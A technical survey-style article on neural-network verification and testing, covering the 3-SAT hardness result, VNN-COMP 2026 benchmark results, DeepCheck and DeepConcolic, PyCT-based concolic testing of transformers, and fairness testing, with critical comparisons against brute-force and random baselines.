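A ReLU network can encode a 3-SAT problem, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or c", the neuron max(0, 1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 if all three variables are false and 0 otherwise. A negated variable enters as 1 − a instead of a. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also computes x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable x, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. If an input counts as a failure when all these quantities are zero, the network has a failing input exactly when the clauses have a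 solution. A fast method for finding failing inputs in every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, along with every other problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

The theorem is about the worst case as networks grow, so it does not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. The construction needs one input per variable, so it doesn't apply to a one-layer network with two inputs, where a tester can check all the regions in time polynomial in the number of neurons. Even networks built from 3-SAT problems can be manageable if they are small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* included 100 of them, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all 100.

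Nor does the theorem give any reason to think that trained networks are easy. That has to be settled by trying them.

### What the tools can solve

The organisers of the 2026 competition ran 13 tools on equal-cost cloud machines. Each *instance* consisted of a network, a property (including the permitted inputs) and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five of the 24 benchmarks show how much the problems vary:

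| Benchmark | Parameters (weights and biases) | Inputs | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

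The 94 per cent falls to 91 per cent without the tiny safeNLP networks, which account for almost a third of all instances. Participants also propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones count, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24. This doesn't necessarily favour their tool, since they removed CIFAR-100 cases that a simple bound could already prove. But because participants help choose the benchmarks, the total is a poor measure of progress from year to year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the 2025 competition had only 16 benchmarks in its main track.

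ACAS Xu shows the progress more clearly. Early attempts took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the time limit of just under two minutes each. Better hardware must account for part of the speedup, but the tools clearly aren't checking 20 billion regions.

The number of parameters is a bad guide to difficulty. VGG16 is roughly 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its instances. Some of the VGG16 problems change only a single pixel, which probably leaves most neurons decided, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. (Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known failures, so false proofs could easily have gone unnoticed.)

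The Relusplitter benchmark provides more direct evidence. It rewrites a network to have more undecided neurons while computing the same function, which makes the same property harder to verify. α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 instances, but several other tools did much worse.

Another benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Before the competition, the benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, and 2,994 timed out. On the worst network, 14 per cent timed out. He then chose 60 instances for the competition, deliberately including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, with an average limit of six minutes per instance, and no other tool solved more than 33.

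All of the image results concern small regions around particular images. For the vision transformers, each of the 3,072 colour values could change by at most 1/255, which is one step up or down on the usual 256-value scale. A proof covers only this region, which contains about 10⁻⁵⁹³² of all possible images of that size. The tools cover close to a network's whole domain only when the network has very few inputs. One benchmark checks safety conditions for control systems with two to six state variables across the entire permitted range, and three tools solved all 12 of its instances.

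Language models are far too large for exact solvers. In the safeNLP benchmark, a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only a classifier with 128 hidden neurons that takes the list as input.

For a tester, the counterexamples are as useful as the proofs, because each one is a test that can be run on the network. Most of them didn't require an exact search, which helped much more with proving safety on these problems. The competition's simplest baseline, SuperSimple, first looks for failures with a gradient attack, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that pushes the output towards failure. It then tries to prove the property from bounds, without splitting any neurons. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27 per cent as many.

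The exception is SoundnessBench, which contains counterexamples hidden where gradient attacks were unlikely to find them, in order to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and SuperSimple found none. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark. Because the failures are artificial, the result doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces similar ones, but it does show that a systematic search can find them in a network with 1.7 million parameters.

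## Choosing which neuron to flip: DeepCheck and DeepConcolic

A complete verifier has to account for every activation pattern in a region, which limits the networks it can handle. A tester who only wants failures can solve one small problem at a time and stop at any point, but has to choose which problem to solve next. DeepCheck and DeepConcolic, both from 2018, were among the first tools to apply symbolic execution to neural networks. To choose the next problem, DeepCheck ranks pixels by their effect on the network's output, while DeepConcolic ranks neurons by how close they are to switching on. The two teams worked independently, though *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) covers both tools under one heading.

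### DeepCheck's ranking of pixels

Gopinath and colleagues write the network out as ordinary code, with a loop and an "if" for each neuron. They then run one image through it and store, next to each neuron's value, a list of coefficients recording how that value depends on each input. The small network with neurons A, B, C and D shows the bookkeeping. At the input (0, 1), the list for A is (4, 1) and the list for C is (−1, 1). B is inactive, so the code resets its list from (0, −2) to (0, 0). The list for D is then

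3 × (4, 1) + 6 × (0, 0) − 5 × (−1, 1) = (17, −2),

which matches the formula 17x₁ − 2x₂ found earlier by substitution. This takes a single run and no solver.

In the digit classifier, each label's score ends up with 784 coefficients, one per pixel. DeepCheck ranks the pixels using the coefficients for the label the network chose. It can rank them by the coefficient itself, its absolute value, or the coefficient multiplied by the pixel's value. The last, which Gopinath and colleagues call *coi*, measures how much the pixel contributes to that label's score.

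DeepCheck attacks a pixel by using Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, to search for a pixel value that changes the label without changing the path.

In the main example, an image of a 3, only one pixel works. It ranks 21st by *coi*, whereas a scan from the top left corner reaches it on the 346th attempt. This scan is a weak baseline because its first attempts are wasted on the blank margins of the images, which come from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Trying the pixels in random order is a fairer comparison. If k of the 784 pixels work, finding the first one in random order takes 785/(k + 1) attempts on average, which gives the fourth column below. The other figures are from Gopinath and colleagues.

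| Digit | Pixels that work | Attempts in scan order | Attempts in random order (average) | Attempts in *coi* order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 244 | 30 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 489 | 157 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 516 | 393 | 19 |
| 3 | 1 | 346 | 393 | 21 |
| 4 | 6 | 71 | 112 | 1 |
| 5 | 36 | 103 | 21 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 486 | 393 | 2 |
| 7 | 47 | 156 | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 211 | 262 | 19 |
| 9 | 3 | 240 | 196 | 13 |

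Random order beats the scan on seven of the ten images, and the *coi* ranking beats both on all ten. The test is small, with one network and one training image per digit, but the ranking clearly helps. The scoring rule also matters. On the image of a 3, ranking by the coefficient alone takes 169 attempts, and ranking by its absolute size takes 254.

DeepCheck could probably rank pixels even better by using the difference between each pixel's coefficients in the two lists, because a 3 becomes an 8 only when the score for 8 overtakes the score for 3. It calculates both lists but uses only one for the ranking.

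For two-pixel attacks, Gopinath and colleagues take the top 39 pixels by *coi*, which form 741 pairs. On the image of the 3, 93 of these pairs work. Of those, 38 include the pixel that works alone, and these were bound to succeed because the solver can leave the other pixel unchanged. In the remaining 55, neither pixel works alone. On nine of the ten images, the top four pixels include a working pair, so the search needs at most six attempts.

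Gopinath and colleagues count attempts rather than running time. On this network, a much cruder method, trying every one-pixel change, would take less time. An image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are about 200,000 such changes. The network needs only about 8,000 multiplications per image, so a laptop could try them all in a few seconds.

This crude search would also find attacks that DeepCheck can't, because DeepCheck never negates a hidden branch. The finding that only one pixel works therefore holds only within the image's own linear region. DeepCheck searches a single path thoroughly, but it never moves from one path to the next, which is the step that makes concolic testing systematic.

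### DeepConcolic's loop

DeepConcolic does move between paths. Sun and colleagues give it a list of coverage requirements, each written as a logical formula. For *neuron coverage*, which asks that at least one test activate each hidden neuron, there is one formula per neuron: "there exists an input x with u(x) ≥ 0". The coverage score is the share of formulas that the test suite satisfies. Checking a given suite is fast, but deciding whether any suite could satisfy a requirement is NP-complete, so the tool has to be able to give up. It works as follows:

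1. Start with a test suite that contains one seed image, and cross off every requirement that it satisfies.
2. Run the network on all the tests in the suite, and choose the test and the remaining requirement that are closest to a match.
3. Use a symbolic step to calculate a new input, near the chosen test, that satisfies the requirement.
4. Check that the new input is valid, meaning that it lies within a set distance of some image with a known label. If it is, add it to the suite. If not, choose again, and abandon the requirement once the attempts have cost too much.
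5. When every requirement is either satisfied or abandoned, pass the suite to the oracle. A test fails if the network gives it a different label from the nearest image with a known label.

New tests join the suite and can be starting points in later rounds, so the search can cross several boundaries in a row. This helps it flip neurons that it can't flip directly from the original seed.

The choice in step 2 corresponds to SAGE's choice of which input to expand next. For neuron coverage, DeepConcolic looks for a neuron that no test has activated, meaning that its pre-activation u is negative on every test. Values in different layers can have very different sizes, so DeepConcolic multiplies u by a factor for the layer, which Sun and colleagues estimate from a large sample of inputs. It then picks the neuron and test for which the scaled u is closest to zero. Suppose values go down to about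 −10 in one layer and about −100 in the next. A neuron at −1 in the first layer is then a tenth of the way down the range, while a neuron at −2 in the second is only a fiftieth. DeepConcolic tries the second neuron first, although its unscaled value is further from zero.

This rule takes little compute, since it needs only runs of the network, but it measures closeness by u, while the linear program minimises the change to the image. A small change in u can require a large change in the image. For a first-layer neuron, the smallest L∞ change that brings u to zero is |u| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, if the limits on pixel values allow it. A neuron with u = −1 and absolute weights that add up to 10 needs a change of 0.1 in each input. Another neuron in the same layer, with u = −0.5 and absolute weights that add up to 1, needs a change of 0.5. DeepConcolic picks the second because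 its u is closer to zero, even though it needs the larger change. The layer factor can't correct this because it is the same for both neurons. DeepCheck's coefficient lists would supply these sums for deeper neurons too, which would give at least a lower limit on the change.

The rule also doesn't depend on whether a neuron affects the label. It lets the search raise coverage efficiently, but this helps find failures only if coverage and failures are correlated.

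Step 3 depends on the distance used. For L∞, DeepConcolic flips the neuron with the linear program described earlier. Sun and colleagues also use the L0 distance, the number of pixels that change, which a linear program can't express. For L0 they use a global optimisation method that searches for an image that meets the requirement without fixing an activation pattern. They classify this as symbolic analysis because it handles a set of test cases in a single run, but that is a loose use of the term, and only their L∞ results are evidence about negating branches.

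### Coverage and adversarial examples

Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on a 24-core machine with a 12-hour limit. They compared DeepConcolic's neuron coverage with that of DeepXplore, a 2017 tool by Kexin Pei and colleagues that uses gradients to search for inputs that make several networks disagree and activate new neurons. Both tools started from a single random image. The test networks classified MNIST digits and small colour photographs from the ten categories of CIFAR-10.

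| Tool and setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, L∞ | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, L0 | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| DeepXplore, lighting changes | 80.77% | 77.56% |
| DeepXplore, occlusion | 82.68% | 81.48% |
| DeepXplore, blackout | 81.61% | 83.25% |

DeepConcolic has the higher coverage throughout, though with L∞ on CIFAR-10 it leads DeepXplore's best setting by less than two percentage points. The setup of the comparison also favours DeepConcolic. DeepXplore finished in seconds, and if a run took ten seconds, a tester could restart it from more than 4,000 different images in 12 hours. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that DeepXplore normally needs a sizeable set of starting images. DeepXplore's settings also restrict it to particular kinds of change, such as lighting, while DeepConcolic can make any pixel changes within the distance limit.

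An even simpler way to raise neuron coverage is to run images from the training set. Sun and colleagues themselves write in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a few of these images can reach 100 per cent coverage. If so, using a solver for this purpose takes far more computation than necessary.

The adversarial examples are more interesting because they are actual failures. Sun and colleagues counted those within an L∞ distance of 0.3 or an L0 distance of 100 pixels. Besides neuron coverage, they used sign-sign coverage, which concerns how a switch in one neuron affects a neuron in the next layer, and boundary coverage, which requires unusually high or low neuron values. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples for each criterion.

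| Criterion | MNIST, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L∞ | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | not run | not run |
| Boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

With neuron coverage, DeepConcolic found some adversarial examples that differ from the original image by one step of brightness per pixel, or in a single pixel. These are the smallest changes possible, so the method finds real failures close to correctly handled images.

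It is hard to say which criterion is best at finding adversarial examples. On MNIST with L∞, the share of adversarial examples is nearly 700 times higher for neuron coverage than for sign-sign coverage, but on CIFAR-10 boundary coverage has the highest share. The experiments also differed in more than the criterion. The neuron coverage runs started from one image and targeted all hidden neurons, whereas the other two started from 1,000 images and targeted only some neurons, to save time. Sign-sign coverage has no L0 results because the optimisation was too slow.

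Sun and colleagues point out that changing the distance can greatly change the number of adversarial examples for the same network, and conclude that researchers should examine coverage criteria under several distances. That is sensible advice, but the L0 runs also used a different search method, which could account for some or all of the difference.

### The comparison with random testing

Sun and colleagues expected concolic testing to suit neural networks partly because images have so many pixels that random testing is difficult. In their survey of the field, they also argue that random changes produce plenty of inputs but can't guarantee that any of them meets a given test objective. Both points are reasonable, but it would take an experiment to show whether concolic testing finds more failures than random testing in the same time. The one comparison with random testing that Sun and colleagues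 ran doesn't show this.

That experiment concerns the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio between the change in the output and the change in the input. A high value means that a small change to an image can have a large effect on the output. The task was to find two inputs near a given image with as high a ratio as possible. For the first MNIST image, the highest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23, and most were below 2. DeepConcolic found a pair with a ratio of 10.38. It also did much better than random pairs across 50 MNIST images and 50 CIFAR-10 images.

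For Lipschitz requirements, DeepConcolic uses *compass search*, a standard optimisation method that needs no derivatives. Compass search tries a step in each direction, keeps a step that improves the result, and shortens the steps when none does. DeepConcolic first moves one input away from the original image to change the output as much as possible, then holds that input fixed and moves the other. This search treats the network as a black box, without negating branches or using activation patterns or path conditions.

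This advantage over random pairs isn't surprising. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, and every weight has the same size w. Moving each pixel by δ in its most effective direction changes the output by 784wδ. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is about √784 × wδ, or 28wδ. Almost any method that uses feedback to choose directions, including an ordinary gradient attack, will do far better than random pairs here. The result is good evidence for guided search over blind sampling, but not for path constraints in particular.

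Sun and colleagues report no random baseline for adversarial examples. A fair one would use the same seeds, distance limit and 12 hours, and count the failures that random changes produce. It isn't obvious which method would find more, because a random test takes much less computation. In the follow-up experiments in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, each linear program for a network with 260 hidden neurons took between 0.58 and 0.91 seconds on a laptop. Running that network once takes about 75,000 multiplications, so the same laptop could probably test several thousand random changes in the time it takes to solve one linear program.

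Random changes might still do worse, because their effects cancel as they do with the random pairs, while a linear program can coordinate hundreds of small pixel changes. But about one in seven tests generated for neuron coverage on MNIST is adversarial, so failures near the seeds may not be very rare. The follow-up paper calls random generation "prohibitively inefficient" for neural networks, but it cites TensorFuzz, a coverage-guided tool by Augustus Odena and Ian Goodfellow, for this claim and reports no measurement of its own.

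### What became of the two tools

The follow-up keeps the linear program but applies it to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, so there are many more targets. The largest of its ten MNIST networks has hidden layers of 76, 55, 74, 98 and 75 neurons, which makes 22,852 pairs. At the reported speeds, solving one linear program per pair would take about four and a half hours. Sun and colleagues therefore tried considering only the ten incoming connections with the largest weights for each neuron. This leaves 3,020 pairs, which would take about 36 minutes to solve.

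Coverage and the share of adversarial examples hardly changed. This may be because the pairs with large weights are the ones that matter, or because the choice of pairs matters little and ten random connections would have done as well. Sun and colleagues didn't try random connections, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

For larger networks, they replaced the linear program with a gradient search that adjusts an image until the required neurons change. The coverage criterion still set the targets, but the search no longer solved path constraints. They used this search on CIFAR-10 and on the VGG16 image classifier. On VGG16 they tested 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of neuron groups, and between 10.5 and 14.6 per cent of the resulting tests were adversarial, depending on group size.

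DeepConcolic developed in the same direction. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with gradient and fuzzing engines alongside the concolic ones, and with criteria that cover learned features instead of single neurons. This version also has extra filters for data such as motion-sensor readings, where a small change can produce an input that no real sensor would record. Berthier and colleagues say that the tool raises coverage more efficiently than random generation, but this claim does not extend to finding failures.

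Members of both original teams then worked together on NeuroSPF, a tool that translates a network into Java so that Symbolic PathFinder, an established symbolic execution program, can analyse it. In *NEUROSPF*, Usman, Noller and colleagues (2021) made one pixel of an MNIST image symbolic, and after 54 seconds the tool found a value that changed the network's answer from 8 to 9. The paper also reports that the original network labels 100 images in 0.1 seconds, so trying all 256 values of that pixel by brute force would take about a quarter of a second.

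A solver has the least advantage over brute force when only one pixel can change, because each added pixel multiplies the number of brute-force runs by 256. Four free pixels give more than four billion combinations. Symbolic execution would be most useful on problems of that size, but Usman and colleagues warn that making every input symbolic "will likely not scale". They present the single-pixel search as an illustration and suggest other uses for the tool, such as repairing a network by making its weights symbolic.

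Few other researchers took up the approach. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, discusses only DeepConcolic and its follow-up under concolic testing. Of the 36 entries in its table of coverage-guided fuzzing tools, 15 use gradients and the rest use random transformations, evolutionary search or image generators. Guo and colleagues attribute the limits of concolic testing to its shallow model of network behavior, which includes only whether individual neurons are active.

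Their survey covers only coverage-guided work, so it leaves out attempts to choose branches in other ways. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, for example, ranks the branches not yet sent to the solver by their estimated influence on the network's output, much as DeepCheck ranked pixels. It compares this search with a black-box method given the same 900 seconds.

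## Concolic testing of transformers

DeepCheck and DeepConcolic rely on ReLU networks being linear once the activation pattern is fixed. Transformers, which are used in language models and many recent image classifiers, don't have this property.

A transformer splits its input into positions, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, and represents each position by a list of numbers. Its characteristic operation is *attention*, through which each position draws on information from the others. Each position uses fixed weights to compute three new lists from its own numbers: a query, a key and a value. Position t's score for position u is the sum of the products of t's query and u's key, entry by entry, divided by √d, where d is the length of a key. A softmax then turns position t's scores s₁, …, s_L into weights. The weight for position u is

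e^(s_u) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_L)),

and position t's output is the average of all the values under these weights.

The linear-programming approach doesn't work for self-attention, for two reasons. The query and the key both depend on the input, so each attention score contains products of inputs, which aren't linear. The softmax then applies exponentials, which most constraint solvers can't handle at all.

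Many transformers also replace the ReLU with a smooth activation function such as GELU, which is u·Φ(u), where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. GELU is almost the same as a ReLU far from zero, with GELU(3) ≈ 2.996 and GELU(−3) ≈ −0.004, but it curves in between. It has no branch condition for concolic testing to negate.

### Numbers that carry their own formulas

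The main attempt to work around these problems uses PyCT, a concolic tester for ordinary Python programs that Yu-Fang Chen, Fang Yu and colleagues introduced in 2021. PyCT replaces each input chosen to be symbolic with an object that holds a concrete value and a formula, such as (2, v). Python lets objects define their own arithmetic, so adding 1 to this object gives (3, v + 1). When the program reaches an "if" that depends on such an object, PyCT records the condition and adds its negation to a queue for the solver.

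This only works while the computation stays in Python. *Concolixir* (Chen, Hong and Yu, 2026) reports that when a program passes one of these objects to an external library, the library may return a plain number without the formula. Neural-network libraries do nearly all their arithmetic in compiled code, so *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis* (Yu, Chi and Chen, 2024) rewrote the layers as plain Python loops, which preserve the formulas but run far more slowly.

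They also added branches to smooth activation functions. Their version of tanh, a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1, checks whether the input u is 0, then whether u ≥ 3, then whether u ≤ −3, and uses the same formula in every case. The checks exist only to give PyCT conditions to negate, and they push the search towards inputs where tanh has almost reached one of its limits. The same trick would work for GELU. But the programmer chooses the thresholds, so the resulting paths reflect the test code as much as the network.

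The exponential function needs another workaround because Python's built-in version returns a plain number. Before calling it, Yu and colleagues reduce the argument to a value u between 0 and 1, where 1 + u < e^u < 1 + 2u, and record this inequality as a final condition. If u is 0.5, e^u becomes the constant 1.649, and the condition holds only while u is between about 0.324 and 0.649. Negating this condition makes the solver search for an input that moves u out of this interval.

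They tested five small networks this way. Four classify handwritten digits from MNIST. The fifth takes 20 days of share prices and outputs a decision to buy, sell or do nothing. Two of the digit classifiers are convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filter across an image. The others are recurrent. An RNN processes its input one step at a time, and an LSTM is an RNN with a more elaborate memory. The search could change up to 32 pixels of a digit, or up to eight numbers in a price series. The table gives the percentage of inputs for which the search changed the network's answer.

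| Network | Parameters | Oldest condition first | Newest condition first | Oldest first, random inputs symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 678 | 53% | 87% | 6% |
| Larger CNN | 2,418 | 73% | 59% | 3% |
| RNN | 2,282 | 62% | 9% | 12% |
| LSTM | 3,050 | 60% | 4% | 2% |
| Share-price LSTM | 939 | 97% | 87% | 61% |

In the third and fourth columns, Yu and colleagues chose the symbolic inputs by *SHAP value*, an estimate of how much each input contributed to the network's answer. In the last column, they chose them at random. With the same solver, success on the larger CNN falls from 73 to 3 per cent. The choice of pixels matters a lot, but the experiment doesn't show how much the solver adds, because they didn't test random values on the SHAP-chosen pixels.

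The order of the queue matters too, and no order is best for every network. With one symbolic pixel, oldest-first search changed the answer for at most 4 per cent of the digits on any of the four classifiers.

PyCT also did better than DeepConcolic in this study, changing 71.1 per cent of the small CNN's answers compared with 7.2 per cent. But PyCT had up to five ten-minute attempts per image, with more pixels each time, while DeepConcolic had ten minutes in total.

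None of the attacks succeeded on a sixth network, an LSTM with 53,301 parameters that classifies film reviews. Runs with one symbolic number took about 15 minutes on average, and no run with 100 symbolic numbers finished within 12 hours. Even a successful attack would have been hard to interpret, because the symbolic inputs were entries in the numerical representation of the words, and a changed entry might not correspond to any word.

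### Attention in plain Python

*Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, by Chih-Duo Hong and colleagues, extends PyCT to transformers. The branches in the attention code come mainly from a step in softmax that prevents overflow. The exponential of a large score can exceed the largest number a computer can store, so standard softmax code first finds the largest score in each row and subtracts it from every score in that row. In Python, finding the largest score takes a loop with an "if", and each comparison gives PyCT a condition to negate.

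A toy example from the paper shows what the solver receives. The input has two positions with one number each, (v, 1), and v is symbolic with a starting value of 2. The weights give the following scores, before the division by √2:

| | Score for position 1 | Score for position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 3(v + 1)² | 6(v + 1) |
| Position 2 | 6(v + 1) | 12 |

At v = 2 the rows are (27, 18) and (18, 12), so the first score is larger in both. The run therefore records two conditions, 6(v + 1) ≤ 3(v + 1)² and 12 ≤ 6(v + 1). Keeping the first and negating the second requires v ≤ −1, for example v = −3.

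The square in the table comes from multiplying a query by a key. A quadratic condition in one unknown is manageable, but the exponential in the next step is not, so Hong and colleagues fix each exponential at its concrete value. At v = 2, position 2 gives a weight of 0.986 to position 1 and 0.014 to itself, and PyCT treats both weights as constants afterwards. The two outputs of the attention layer are therefore the linear formulas 2.994v + 4.006 and 2.958v + 4.042. Because the next attention layer again starts from linear expressions, the formulas don't grow more complicated with every layer.

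This makes the two formulas less accurate. At v = −3 they give about −4.98 and −4.83, but running the layer gives −5 and 7. The second is far off because position 2 now puts nearly all its weight on itself instead of on position 1. The comparison that the solver negated was exact, since the code computes the scores before any exponential, but every formula after the softmax uses the old weights.

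PyCT runs the network on each solution, so every label change it reports is real. The paper describes the fixed exponentials as an under-approximation, meaning that the search covers only some of the possible branches and may miss label changes. The formulas can also be wrong in the other direction, in which case the solver returns inputs that don't take the intended branch. In either case, emptying the queue proves nothing about the network, whereas completing a DART search does.

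These branches also differ from those of a ReLU. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so the function would be the same without the search for the maximum. The branch identifies the position that receives the most attention, but the weights change smoothly when it flips. In the toy example, position 2's scores are equal at v = 1, so the two weights are 0.5 each. The solution v = −3 changes the output so much because it lies far past that point. PyCT accepts any value that satisfies the conditions instead of minimising the distance to the seed, and it limits the change to the input by making very few numbers symbolic.

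### Ranking the branches

One attention operation over 64 positions makes 4,032 comparisons between different scores, and a transformer performs several such operations in each layer. Conditions late in a path are also large because each includes all the earlier ones, and some exceeded a gigabyte in the experiments.

Hong and colleagues rank pending branches by their estimated influence on the output, using SHAP values for neurons. A SHAP value is the average effect of including a quantity, taken over all combinations of the other quantities that might already be included, relative to a set of ordinary background inputs. For a linear function of independent inputs, it reduces to the weight times the difference between the input and its average. For example, if the score is 3x₁ + x₂, both inputs average 0.5, and the current input is (0.6, 0.9), then the SHAP values are 0.3 and 0.4. This is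 close to DeepCheck's *coi* ranking, except that *coi* doesn't subtract the average.

The influence of a branch is the average absolute SHAP value of the neurons associated with it. For a comparison in the softmax, those neurons are all the layer's outputs at that row's position. Every comparison in a row therefore has the same influence, so the ranking can help choose which position to disturb but not which comparison in the row to negate. The tool calculates the SHAP values once, before the search, and doesn't update them as the input changes.

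Hong and colleagues compared this ranking with the oldest-first order on two transformers that classify small greyscale images of clothing. One has a single attention layer and 8,747 parameters. The other has two attention layers and 103,795 parameters, about twice as many as the film-review LSTM. Each attempt could run for up to an hour. The table gives the number of attempts that changed the label.

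| Transformer | Symbolic pixels | Ranked by influence | Oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 | 67 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| One layer | 2 | 6 of 31 | 1 of 33 |
| Two layers | 1 | 8 of 29 and 7 of 29 (two versions) | 11 of 29 |

Two extra successes in 100 could easily be chance. Ranking did save some work on the one-layer transformer. With it, successful one-pixel searches solved about half as many conditions and took 1,031 seconds on average instead of 1,272.

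For the two-layer transformer, the researchers tried two versions of the ranking to handle large conditions. One solves conditions from early layers first, and the other skips any condition that takes more than 30 seconds to build. Both still found fewer label changes than the oldest-first order, which gets through many small conditions in the same time. Targeting an influential branch late in the network helps little if building its condition takes most of the available time.

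### DeepConcolic and brute force

Hong and colleagues also compared PyCT with DeepConcolic on a 678-parameter CNN that classifies MNIST digits. PyCT could change up to eight pixels. It changed the label of 39 of 99 images with the influence ranking and 15 with the oldest-first order, so ranking helped much more on this CNN than on the transformers.

DeepConcolic changed 94 labels out of 100 with the L0 distance, in well under a minute each, but it altered the images heavily. With the L∞ distance it left the images looking almost the same and changed one label out of 100. These success rates don't show which search is better, because the tools had very different limits on how much they could change an image.

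The transformer experiments only compare different orders of the same queue, which doesn't show that the label changes are hard to find. When one pixel is symbolic, it can take only 256 values in an ordinary image file. A graphics card can run the network on all 256 in a second or so, which would find every label change those values can cause.

A tester who doesn't know which pixel to change could sweep all 784, as with DeepCheck's digits. At 1,000 images per second, which should be realistic for networks of this size on a graphics card, the 200,704 runs take less than three and a half minutes, about an eighteenth of PyCT's one-hour limit. If the sweep found no single-pixel change that works, it would also prove that none exists.

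Hong and colleagues do not report running either of these sweeps or a gradient attack. A single gradient calculation estimates the effect of a small change to each pixel, so a tester could sweep only the ten most promising pixels, which would take 2,560 runs.

They also don't report what happens when the chosen pixel gets random values instead of the solver's, so, as in the 2024 study, it is unclear how much the solver adds to a good choice of pixel.

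A fair comparison with a method that needs no preparation would also count the time PyCT spends calculating SHAP values before the search.

PyCT counts a success whenever the new label differs from the old one, even if the old one was wrong, so not every success is a new error. Changing one pixel should not change the correct label, so at least one of the two answers is wrong. But that may be the network's answer to the original image, which an ordinary test on labelled images would have revealed. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of the two transformers, so readers can't estimate how many of the label changes started from a wrong label.

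The experiment shows that a concolic tester can run a small transformer, extract usable conditions from its attention layers and turn them into inputs that change the output. But with only one symbolic pixel, the test is too easy to show that concolic testing is worth the effort. Two pixels would not be much harder, because a given pair has only 65,536 combinations of values, few enough to try them all on a small network.

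### Testing for unfair decisions

PyCT has also been applied to fairness, where deciding whether an output is a failure is much easier. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) defines a classifier as unfair if changing only a *protected attribute*, such as race, age or sex, changes its decision about somebody. A test can therefore detect a failure by comparing the two decisions, without knowing the correct one.

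In their first experiment, the researchers took 1,500 records as seeds, made one protected attribute symbolic and searched for a value that changed the decision. PyCT found violations in 23 of 25 small networks, while Fairify, an existing verifier, found violations in 19 of them. PyCT succeeded on five networks where Fairify failed, but missed a violation that Fairify found in one other network.

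The same results include a random test that shows how rare the violations are. Huang and colleagues drew records, changed the protected attribute at random and counted how often the decision changed over about 10,000 trials per network.

| Random test | Networks | PyCT found a violation | Fairify found a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found violations, in 0.45–2.48% of trials | 19 | 19 | 14 |
| Found none | 6 | 4 | 5 |

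Random testing would need about 220 trials on average for the hardest of the first 19 networks, and far fewer for most of the others. All five of PyCT's wins over Fairify are in this group. PyCT's four successes in the second group are more impressive because random testing found nothing there, but Fairify found violations in the same four networks and one more.

Even those four don't require a solver. In this experiment PyCT changes only one attribute of a known record, so a tester could try every value. With 100 possible ages, checking all 1,500 records takes 150,000 runs of a small network, which should take seconds. PyCT reportedly took about ten hours for one of the four. On another network, it spent 14.5 hours checking 1,500 records for an effect of sex and found none. If the data record sex as one of two values, 1,500 additional runs would have been enough to check this.

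The paper's more interesting construction also lets the other attributes vary. Its tool, PyFair, joins two copies of a network and gives them the same unprotected attributes, n, but different protected attributes, p and p′. The combined network outputs 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 otherwise. Finding an unfair decision then becomes an ordinary search for an input (p, n, p′) with output 1, and the search is no longer limited to people in the dataset. This is a better use of path constraints because there are usually far too many combinations of attributes to try them all.

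PyFair found violations in 15 of the 17 combined networks that Huang and colleagues tested. The random test had also found no violations in the other two, but Fairify, another systematic tool, had already found a violation in one of them.

Huang and colleagues also tested a network before and after three kinds of retraining intended to make it fairer, and PyFair found violations in all four versions. The paper correctly concludes that a lower rate of unfair decisions in a random sample doesn't mean there are none. However, the random test still found violations in at least 1 per cent of trials on every retrained version, so about 100 random trials would have been enough to show this, whereas PyFair took between four and seven hours on each.

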